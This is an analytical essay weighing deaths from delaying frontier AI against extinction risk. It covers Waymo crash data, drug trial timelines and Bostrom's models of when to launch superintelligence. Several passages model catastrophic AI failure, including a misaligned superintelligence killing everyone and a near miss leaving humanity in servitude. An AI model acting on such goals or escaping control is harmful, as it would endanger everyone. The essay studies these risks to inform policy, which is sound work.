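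Even without this overlap, adding the two effects together would overstate the total. If new cures had already reduced deaths from 63 million to 21 million a year, the same 1 percent loss of income would cause 42,000 extra deaths a year rather than 126,000.

### Deaths, life-years and QALYs

Unless medicine can stop ageing, it saves lives only by postponing deaths. According to the Global Burden of Disease study, the age-adjusted death rate has fallen by two-thirds since 1950, but the number of deaths each year has risen by 35 percent because there are more people and they are older. In a count of deaths, one postponed by six months counts the same as one postponed by seventy years.

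Counting life-years solves this problem. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, another paper from the same study, multiplies the deaths at each age by the number of years a person of that age could still expect to live. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) also account for health, so a year in severe pain counts for less than one in good health.

The table applies these measures to the 60.1 million deaths of 2023, including 4.67 million among children under five. The calculations use illustrative assumptions that a child saved from death would live another 70 years and anyone else another 15 on average, with quality weights of 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. The last row uses the lifespan of 1,400 years that Bostrom derives from a constant 0.07 percent annual risk of death (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

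| Measure | Total for one year's deaths | Share from children under five |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 60.1 million | 8% |
| Life-years, with ordinary lifespans | 1.16 billion | 28% |
| QALYs, with ordinary lifespans | 0.88 billion | 34% |
| Life-years, with 1,400 more years each | 84 billion | 8% |

With ordinary lifespans, saving a child gains almost five times as many life-years as saving someone older. A cancer drug that mostly helps people in their eighties therefore looks much less valuable when measured in life-years than in deaths prevented. If AI could stop ageing, the difference would disappear, because an 85-year-old and a five-year-old would both gain about 1,400 years. When Barnett compares his figure of 680 million deaths with the death tolls of great wars, he acknowledges that the comparison depends on AI greatly extending human life, because soldiers mostly die young and most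 other people die old.

The 84 billion also depends on whether a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. At 3 percent a year, the middle discount rate Bostrom tries, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years of life today, which reduces the total to around 2 billion.

People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. When he adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times.

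Counting in QALYs can also raise the total, because it includes illnesses that make people miserable without killing them. Amodei expects AI to cure or prevent most mental illness, and writes that addiction, depression, schizophrenia and similar conditions leave hundreds of millions of people with a very low quality of life. If treatment raised the quality of life of 300 million of them by 0.2, the world would gain 60 million QALYs a year.

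### How the totals compare

| Way of counting | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Every death in the world | 60 to 63 million | Upper bound |
| Deaths that Bostrom's rejuvenation medicine would avert | About 57 million | Upper bound for AI that stops ageing but leaves young adults' risks unchanged |
| 50 to 100 years of progress at the pace since 1950 | 30 to 40 million | Estimate that depends on Amodei's guess |
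| Income 1 percent lower for ten years | 1.26 million | Worked example with invented figures |

All four rows assume that the whole delay reaches patients (k = 1).

No technology can prevent more deaths than would otherwise occur, so the total number of deaths is an upper limit on the lives lost to delay. That limit rises as the population ages, and Barnett's 680 million is a fair estimate of it for the next ten years. Using it as the expected toll assumes that AI will cure everything, which nobody has shown. Life-years have no such limit, because the total depends on how long the people saved would go on to live.

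The compressed century gives an actual estimate, which could be too high or too low. It comes close to the ceiling because a hundred years of progress at the recent pace would avert more than three-quarters of deaths. The number of deaths therefore differs by a factor of about two at most between someone who expects AI to end ageing and someone who expects only a century of ordinary progress. The gap in life-years is far larger.

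For the 25 days of OpenAI's two pauses, the upper limit is 4.3 million lives lost, and the estimate based on faster science is 2 to 3 million. The actual number was probably far smaller, since the pauses are unlikely to have delayed every cure by the full 25 days.

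## How fast frontier AI would save lives

The estimates of lives lost to a one-year delay assume that cures reach patients a full year later, so k is 1. If the delay doesn't change when a cure arrives, k is 0. Nobody has measured k for frontier AI. Driverless cars are a useful first case because they already carry passengers and regulators have restricted them.

### Driverless cars

By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes.

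Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It counts human crashes from police records in the same counties, then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Local figures matter because crash risk varies widely by place. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) cites the company's finding that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

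About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward to include them. In its data up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and the adjusted human rate was 3.91, a reduction of 82 percent. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and the reduction would be 73 percent. The figures for serious injuries include no adjustment and show an even larger reduction, so the adjustment does not explain the result.

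IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report, the researchers found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its overall crash rate was 68 percent lower. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

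The comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car, because the human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, and people in old cars without modern safety features. It also does not adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so results from past miles may not apply to today's cars.

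There is less evidence on deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo does not report a separate result for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. It is reasonable to expect that cars that prevent most serious injuries also prevent most deaths, but nobody has yet shown how many.

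If every American car were 82 percent less deadly, about 30,000 fewer people would die on the roads each year. But Waymo's cars drove only about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, a rate of 200 million a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion. Six years after Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix, its cars cover about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the country and probably save around two lives a year. Rules are only part of the reason Waymo is still so small, since the company also has to equip every car and test its system in each new city.

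### The price of waiting for a nearly perfect car

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, modelled what would happen if regulators held driverless cars back until they were almost flawless. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
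| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting twenty years to sell driverless cars leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. But buyers adopt the later, safer cars faster, so driverless cars become common only ten years late, which makes k about one-half by that measure. The additional deaths also come mostly in later years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early sale might prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

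Selling self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. This result depends on the assumption that cars improve by driving, so those sold earlier become safe earlier. It also depends on regulators knowing that a car is already 10 percent safer than a human driver, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to establish this before the cars were in wide use. Kalra thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes, because a public backlash against one bad crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would.

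California's freeway ban of November 2026 is an actual example of such a delay. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still gives more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

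Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, so the 82 percent figure can't establish that the ban causes deaths. The direct loss is small in any case. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ride in ten included ten miles of freeway, for a total of 500,000 freeway miles a week. Average drivers covering that distance every week would cause one death about every three years. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, the ban would have to last about three years to cause one additional death. It could cause many more if it slowed the company's expansion for years, or save lives if it prevented the crash that Kalra feared.

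### From discovery to patient

A new medicine passes through more steps than a new car service. Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, gave these typical durations for the drug industry:

| Step | Years | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule that acts on a chosen target | 4.5 | Shorten it a great deal |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | Predict some failures in advance |
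| Phase 1 trial, mainly of safety | 1.5 | Little |
| Phase 2 trial, the first real test of whether the drug works | 2.5 | Help choose patients and drugs |
| Phase 3 trial, a larger test | 2.5 | Help recruit patients and analyse data |
| Submission, review and launch | 1.5 | Speed up the paperwork |

The total is 13.5 years, and trials and review take eight of them. Before those 13.5 years begin, scientists have to identify the target, usually a protein involved in the disease, which can take decades. AI may save the most time at that stage, but a table of averages can't show how much.

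After approval, doctors have to prescribe the drug and patients have to be able to get it. This can take longer than the regulator's review, as it did with blood pressure drugs. Measles still killed about 100,000 people in 2023, sixty years after the first vaccine. Those people needed a vaccine that already existed, so delaying a frontier model would have made little difference to them unless AI had made vaccination cheaper or their countries richer.

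Long trials, like a slow rollout, shift the deaths caused by a delay to later years without reducing their number, so they do not make k small. Fixed timetables do not reduce the average effect of a short delay either. If a review board meets every 90 days, a 30-day delay makes one project in three miss a meeting and wait another 90 days, so the average project is still delayed by 30 days.

A delay to frontier AI does not delay a cure when something else would have held up the cure anyway, such as an unfinished factory or a shortage of trial patients or laboratory staff. Researchers can also make up the lost time or find the cure with a different tool.

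A drug already in phase 3 will reach patients on the same date whether or not a new model comes out this year. People who are seriously ill today would therefore lose little from a short pause on frontier AI, although campaigners against delay mention them most often. Most of the people harmed by a pause would be those who fall ill years from now.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

By the start of 2026, drugs designed with AI had reached late trials, with mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing, compared with 4.5 years in the table. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres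 more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the margins of error overlapped. The result justifies a larger trial but does not show that the drug lengthens lives.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had gone further in trials. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it using machine learning and simulations of molecular physics. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had worked better than a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how much the simulations contributed compared with machine learning. Psoriasis rarely kills, so the drug will add little to A, the number of deaths averted each year.

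Some drugs chosen with AI have also failed. Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and picked out REC-994 as a treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer-term data did not confirm early signs of benefit.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that, up to 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, compared with the 54 percent that Paul and his colleagues gave for the industry. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, against an industry figure of 34 percent. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, but these results suggest that AI was already good at designing safe molecules and not yet noticeably better at finding effective ones.

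Raising the success rate of drug trials matters more than saving a few years at the start of development. Only about 12 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, and phase 2 has the highest failure rate of any step. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, companies would get about twice as many medicines from the same number of phase 1 trials.

### Whether institutions or capability set the pace

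In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations, more than the abilities of the models, will determine how quickly AI changes the world. They expect AI to improve rapidly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also want institutions to reform.

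Testing a cure takes years and needs volunteers, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes. Once a cure is proven, hospitals, insurers and regulators have to change their practices. If these institutions are already working at full capacity, a better model only adds to the treatments waiting to be tested or adopted, so delaying it causes few deaths. Reforming trials would save more lives than loosening AI rules, whatever happens to frontier AI.

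Stronger AI could shorten the trials themselves, however. Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work has a basis in statistics. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

**Patients needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (size of the effect)²**

Researchers can measure a drug's effect in standard deviations, a unit for how much patients normally differ from one another. A trial needs about 400 patients in each group to detect a weak effect of 0.2, but only 25 to detect a strong effect of 0.8. Researchers can recruit 50 patients much faster than 800, and they need few hospitals to do it.

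A small trial can't rule out rare harms. To be reasonably confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. Even strong benefits can take time to appear. A drug that slows ageing might improve blood tests within months, but regulators would want to know whether people lived longer. AI might one day predict the outcome well enough to replace part of a trial, but regulators would first need a long record of correct predictions, which only trials could provide.

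Bostrom, who argues for accepting considerable risk to get superintelligence sooner, concedes that systems just short of artificial general intelligence are unlikely to cut mortality quickly, because trials and rollout take time. This helps both sides, since a brief delay to such systems would cause few deaths in the near term, but the systems would also do little for people who die during a longer pause before superintelligence. In his basic timing model, mortality falls as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched, which leaves out the years that even an excellent treatment would need to reach several billion people.

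### Whether narrow AI could supply the cures

Safety advocates often reply that medicine can advance without frontier AI. Aguirre's proposal to prohibit superintelligence would leave developers free to build narrow AI for particular tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has given biologists about 200 million predicted protein structures, though it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. A rule that delayed the next general-purpose model could also exempt the software that drives Waymo's cars, so the lives those cars save would not count against the rule.

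The objection is that narrow tools solve only the part of the problem that someone has already defined. A scientist still has to decide which protein to study, read the literature, plan the experiment and interpret surprising results. General models increasingly do this work. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, built on its general model Gemini, identified existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Barnett also thinks most of the medical benefit will come from general AI agents, which implies that narrow tools can't replace them.

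The boundary between narrow and general AI is blurred in driving too. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's general model Genie 3, for training and testing its cars. A rule that delayed such models might therefore slow a narrow product like self-driving cars. Narrow AI is not always safe either, since a program that is very good at designing viruses for gene therapy might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

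Both sides are partly right, and k depends on the proportions:

**k = share of the benefit that needs the delayed models × share of the lost time that nobody makes up**

Suppose that narrow tools and existing general models could provide 60 percent of the medical benefit on schedule, and that researchers eventually recover half of the time lost on the remaining 40 percent. Then k is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The share of the benefit that needs newer models is likely to grow as general models take over more research. It also grows with the length of the delay, since existing models can do the easier work during a short pause but may run out of useful work during a ten-year ban.

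### A 30-day hold

About 170,000 people die each day, so about 5.1 million would die while regulators held back a frontier model for 30 days. All of those deaths would be due to the hold only if AI could eventually prevent every death and its benefits reached patients a full 30 days later. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths and its benefits reached patients three days later, a tenth of the 30-day hold, the hold would lead to 5.1 million × 0.1 × 0.1 = 51,000 deaths.

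| Share of deaths that AI could prevent | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.1 million | 2.55 million | 510,000 |
| Half | 2.55 million | 1.28 million | 255,000 |
| A tenth | 510,000 | 255,000 | 51,000 |

The lowest figure does not reflect an especially pessimistic view of AI, since a tenth of all deaths is about 6 million a year, more than half as many as cancer causes. Even on these assumptions, the loss would deserve attention, because 51,000 deaths is more than occur on American roads in a year.

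For a hold on one company's model, k is probably below 0.1, because users have substitutes and the developer can continue its research. A worldwide halt to all frontier research would remove both advantages, so k could be well above 0.5 if general models turn out to do most of the science. Such a halt could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths if it lasted 30 days, or millions more if AI would eventually prevent most deaths.

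## Weighing delay against extinction for people alive today

Someone who cares only about people now alive can compare a rule's benefits and harms in a single unit, expected deaths. In the accounting above, the break-even risk reduction is:

**ΔP = (D × k × A) ÷ N**

Suppose a one-year delay in AI holds up treatments for patients by a full year (D = 1, k = 1), and AI could prevent all of the 68 million deaths a year that Barnett expects on average over the coming decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, the break-even reduction in extinction risk, ΔP, is 68 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or 0.83 percentage points. The delay would save more expected lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, but would lose more than it saved if it lowered the risk only to 9.5 percent.

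The break-even falls in proportion if AI could prevent fewer deaths or if less of the delay reaches patients:

| Share of deaths that AI could prevent | Break-even for a one-year delay, k = 1 | Break-even, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 points | 0.17 points |
| Half | 0.41 points | 0.083 points |
| A tenth | 0.083 points | 0.017 points |

The break-even reduction in extinction risk falls further if AI medicine only postpones deaths within ordinary lifespans. By the earlier estimate, the people who die in a year lose about 1.16 billion life-years. Extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion life-years. A one-year delay would therefore break even by cutting extinction risk by 0.35 percentage points, even if AI could have prevented all of that year's early deaths.

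On the highest figures, OpenAI's 25 days of pauses would have had to reduce extinction risk by about 0.06 percentage points to be justified, and a 12-year delay to superintelligence would have to reduce it by about 10. Because a delay cannot remove more risk than exists, someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent and thinks AI would prevent all deaths could justify a delay of at most about six years, even if it made AI perfectly safe. Justifying a long delay requires a high initial risk, a low estimate of how much AI would help people alive today, or some concern for people not yet born.

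### The dispute over 1 percent a year

Participants in online forums on AI risk have debated how much extra risk is worth accepting to get AI a year sooner. One of them wrote that counting only people alive today seemed to imply slowing AI down only if each year of delay removes more than 1 percentage point of extinction risk. He objected that a society that applied this rule consistently would probably destroy itself. A society that accepted a 1 percent chance of extinction every year for a century would have a 63 percent chance of dying out (1 − 0.99^100).

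The arithmetic is right, but it describes a gamble that people repeat every year. As another participant replied, humanity would face this choice about once. Someone who rejects a ten-year delay under the 1 percent rule accepts at most 10 percentage points of additional risk, once. After a successful launch, the same reasoning would allow only much smaller gambles, because few people would still be dying. If the death rate fell to the 0.07 percent a year that Bostrom assumes, getting another technology a year sooner could justify at most 0.07 percentage points of risk. The objection is stronger against a society that keeps taking 1 percent risks without getting the cures.

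In a separate exchange, one participant gave a lower figure. He would accept about a 0.1 percent existential risk for each year saved, mostly because waiting is also dangerous. For example, a war or political upheaval could leave AI under the control of worse people. If deaths during the delay were the only consideration, he would accept just 0.002 percent. For the 8.2 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 164,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the tens of millions who die in a year, so he clearly gave weight to more than the present population's survival.

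His opponent thought most people's values were closer to 1 percent, since societies spend heavily on healthcare and very little on preventing extinction. The first participant answered that societies also spend little on research into ageing, and that people care more about children growing up than about the old living longer. A third participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept even 0.1 percent, and guessed 0.01 percent.

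All of these figures are guesses. Spending is poor evidence for them, because a patient who pays for treatment gets the benefit, while someone who pays to prevent extinction shares it with everyone and so has little reason to pay. The two main participants also disagreed about how much delay would reduce the risk, which probably mattered more. One believed a well-timed five-year slowdown could halve it, and the other believed delay would hardly change it. Halving a 20 percent risk over five years removes 2 percentage points a year, which passes even the 1 percent rule. Halving a 2 percent risk removes 0.2 points a year, which passes only the rules with lower thresholds.

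### Bostrom's surgery

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He likens the decision about launching superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can refuse an operation, have it now, or wait for a better surgeon while the disease continues. His simplest model leaves out waiting and compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it.

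Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, the difference between a life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of just over 30. With it, rejuvenation medicine gives everyone an average of 1,400 more years, unless the launch kills everybody at once. If the probability of that is x, launching raises life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97 percent**

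The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the tolerable risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan would leave the average person about 120 years and raise the tolerable risk to 67 percent. Better lives would also raise it. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now, the tolerable risk in the 20-year case would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

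These percentages are probabilities that everyone dies, which is less likely than a launch going wrong. Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. If so, the tolerable probability of building such an AI would be higher than these percentages.

But few people defend never building superintelligence. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. Finding that launching immediately at a 90 percent risk is better than never launching doesn't show that it is better than waiting ten years to lower the risk to 30 percent.

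### How long to wait

The second model therefore asks for the best launch date. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | years until launch |
| m0 | yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent |
| m1 | yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07 percent |
| p0 | probability that a launch today would kill everyone |
| g | share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year |
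| r | the same rate of progress in continuous form, r = −ln(1 − g) |
| t* | the wait that gives people the longest expected life |

If the launch comes after t years, the risk has fallen to p0 × e^(−rt). Expected remaining life is the time people live before the launch plus the time they can expect afterwards, provided that they survive until then and that the launch succeeds:

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)) ÷ m1**

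The best wait is:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]**

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, an immediate launch is best.

If safety progress is 10 percent a year, r is 0.105. For an initial risk of 20 percent, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243, or 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about 9.4 years.

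The formula refines the break-even calculation. At a risk of 20 percent, waiting another year means that 2.5 percent of people die before the launch. An immediate launch would have had a 20 percent chance of killing them anyway, so the net loss is 2 percentage points. A year of safety work lowers the risk by 0.105 × 20, or 2.1 points, so waiting is barely worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. At this rate of progress, that is the risk at launch whether the initial risk was 20, 50 or 80 percent.

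| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety work both favour an early launch. If safety work removes only 0.1 percent of the risk each year, people grow old and die while waiting for almost no reduction in risk. If it removes 99 percent, the danger is nearly gone within a year, and there is no reason to wait a second year. The longest waits are best when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to accumulate. However, when the initial risk is 99 percent and safety work makes no progress at all, the best choice is never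 to launch.

One reader worried that the launch would never come, because repeating the calculation each year would always justify waiting longer. Under the formula, this doesn't happen as long as safety improves at the expected rate, because each year of waiting lowers the risk and shortens the best remaining wait by exactly one year.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes a constant death rate. A rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The world's population is young, and most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the losses in the early years of a delay, and those losses determine whether a short delay is better than none.

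Among people now alive, the death rate is about 0.8 percent a year and should be about 0.9 percent in a decade. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, putting 0.9 percent into the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to between nine and ten years. The risk at launch falls from 18.6 percent to about 7 percent. With a realistic death rate, Bostrom's method therefore supports a much longer delay, even for someone who cares only about people alive today and expects a 1,400-year life.

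### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other things people might care about, one at a time. The table shows two cases with safety progress of 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Best wait, initial risk 20% | Best wait, initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year they lie ahead | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
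| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the extra years that superintelligence could bring. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life expected if superintelligence goes well shrink to about 33, and the 40 years that people can expect without it shrink to about 18. The highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 percent to roughly 44 percent (1 − 18 ÷ 33). The 97 percent figure therefore holds only for someone who values a year of life many centuries from now as highly as next year.

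A better life after the launch further increases what people stand to gain, which shortens the optimal wait. This effect has a limit, because people with a better future also have more to lose if the launch goes wrong. At the same rates of discounting and safety progress, waiting is still best whenever the risk exceeds about 34 percent, however good life after the launch would be. If that life would be much better than life today, discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

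For risk aversion, Bostrom expresses the falling value of extra years with a standard formula from economics:

**Value of a life = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)**

Here x is the discounted and quality-adjusted length of a life, and γ measures aversion to risk. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ of about 0.26. This value delays the best launch date by a year or two in the table's cases, but people would still launch at a risk of 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

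These risks are much higher than those in an earlier model. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more risk, and worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk. A technique that makes a launch safer can also lead such an actor to launch sooner.

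### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers could then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later, as they run out of easy problems.

His multiphase model divides the time before launch into the years until AGI is ready and a deliberate pause after that. During the pause, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 percent for the next twelve months, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on. At these rates, the first 1.3 years of the pause remove almost half of the risk, while five years of safety work before AGI, at 5 percent a year, remove only 23 percent.

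Suppose that AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until it arrives. If launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause is about nine months, and the risk at launch would be about 9 percent. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 20 percent.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can bring AGI forward. In the 20 percent case, the best plan is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes four and a half years sooner than with the nine-month pause, but the risk is 10.5 percent instead of 9.4. This is the reasoning behind his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would hurry to build AGI, then slow down before putting it into general use.

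The conclusion depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose to illustrate the idea. No AGI exists yet, so nobody knows whether having one to study would speed up safety research that much. The plan also fails if developers hurry and then don't pause. In the same example, launching AGI without a pause carries a 20 percent risk today and a 15 percent risk in five years. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which limits how long it could pause alone.

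In his last model, people no longer know how dangerous the system is. They start by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. The average estimate starts at 50 percent. A pass at that point would lower it to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

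A fixed launch date is then a poor plan, because people can launch after a system passes several tests in a row and keep working on it if it fails. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people spend less time waiting when a system turns out to be fairly safe. People are better off in both cases if whoever controls the launch acts on the results. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, a difference of 820 million expected deaths.

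### Killing most people to save the rest

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. One reader pointed out that, if survivors live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy is the same for a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people. If the first launch is worthwhile under the model, so is the second, which almost everybody would call monstrous.

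Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out how the years of life are distributed among people. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also produces extreme inequality, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

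The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. The reader also argued that gambling with everyone's lives is worse than the alternative for anyone who cares even slightly about what comes afterwards, because the alternative leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild. This is a good objection to treating average life expectancy as the only measure of a policy, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong. People deciding whether to have a risky operation do reason in much this way, although they choose the risk and stake only their own lives.

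### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's models, a failed launch kills people, and no outcome is worse than death. Another reader argued that a near miss could be worse than extinction, because a few powerful people who succeeded in making AI obey them might hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Others replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the pleasure some people take in dominating others.

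Bostrom's formula allows only positive values for life after the launch, but it is easy to extend. Suppose that a failed launch, instead of killing people, gave them 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a success would be good. The condition for launching becomes:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40, so x < 49 percent**

If those years were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 9 percent. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are. Some readers thought Bostrom had deliberately excluded them as "arcane", along with simulations and aliens. That would be odd, since tyranny is much more familiar than the 1,400-year life he does consider.

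### Other ways to live longer

The surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Bostrom also models an alternative in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is ready, before it is in general use. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence even before a treatment exists, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years.

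A reader complained that Bostrom treats the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving the dead for later revival, would indeed justify a slower timeline, but he gave no probability. He thinks progress against ageing has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

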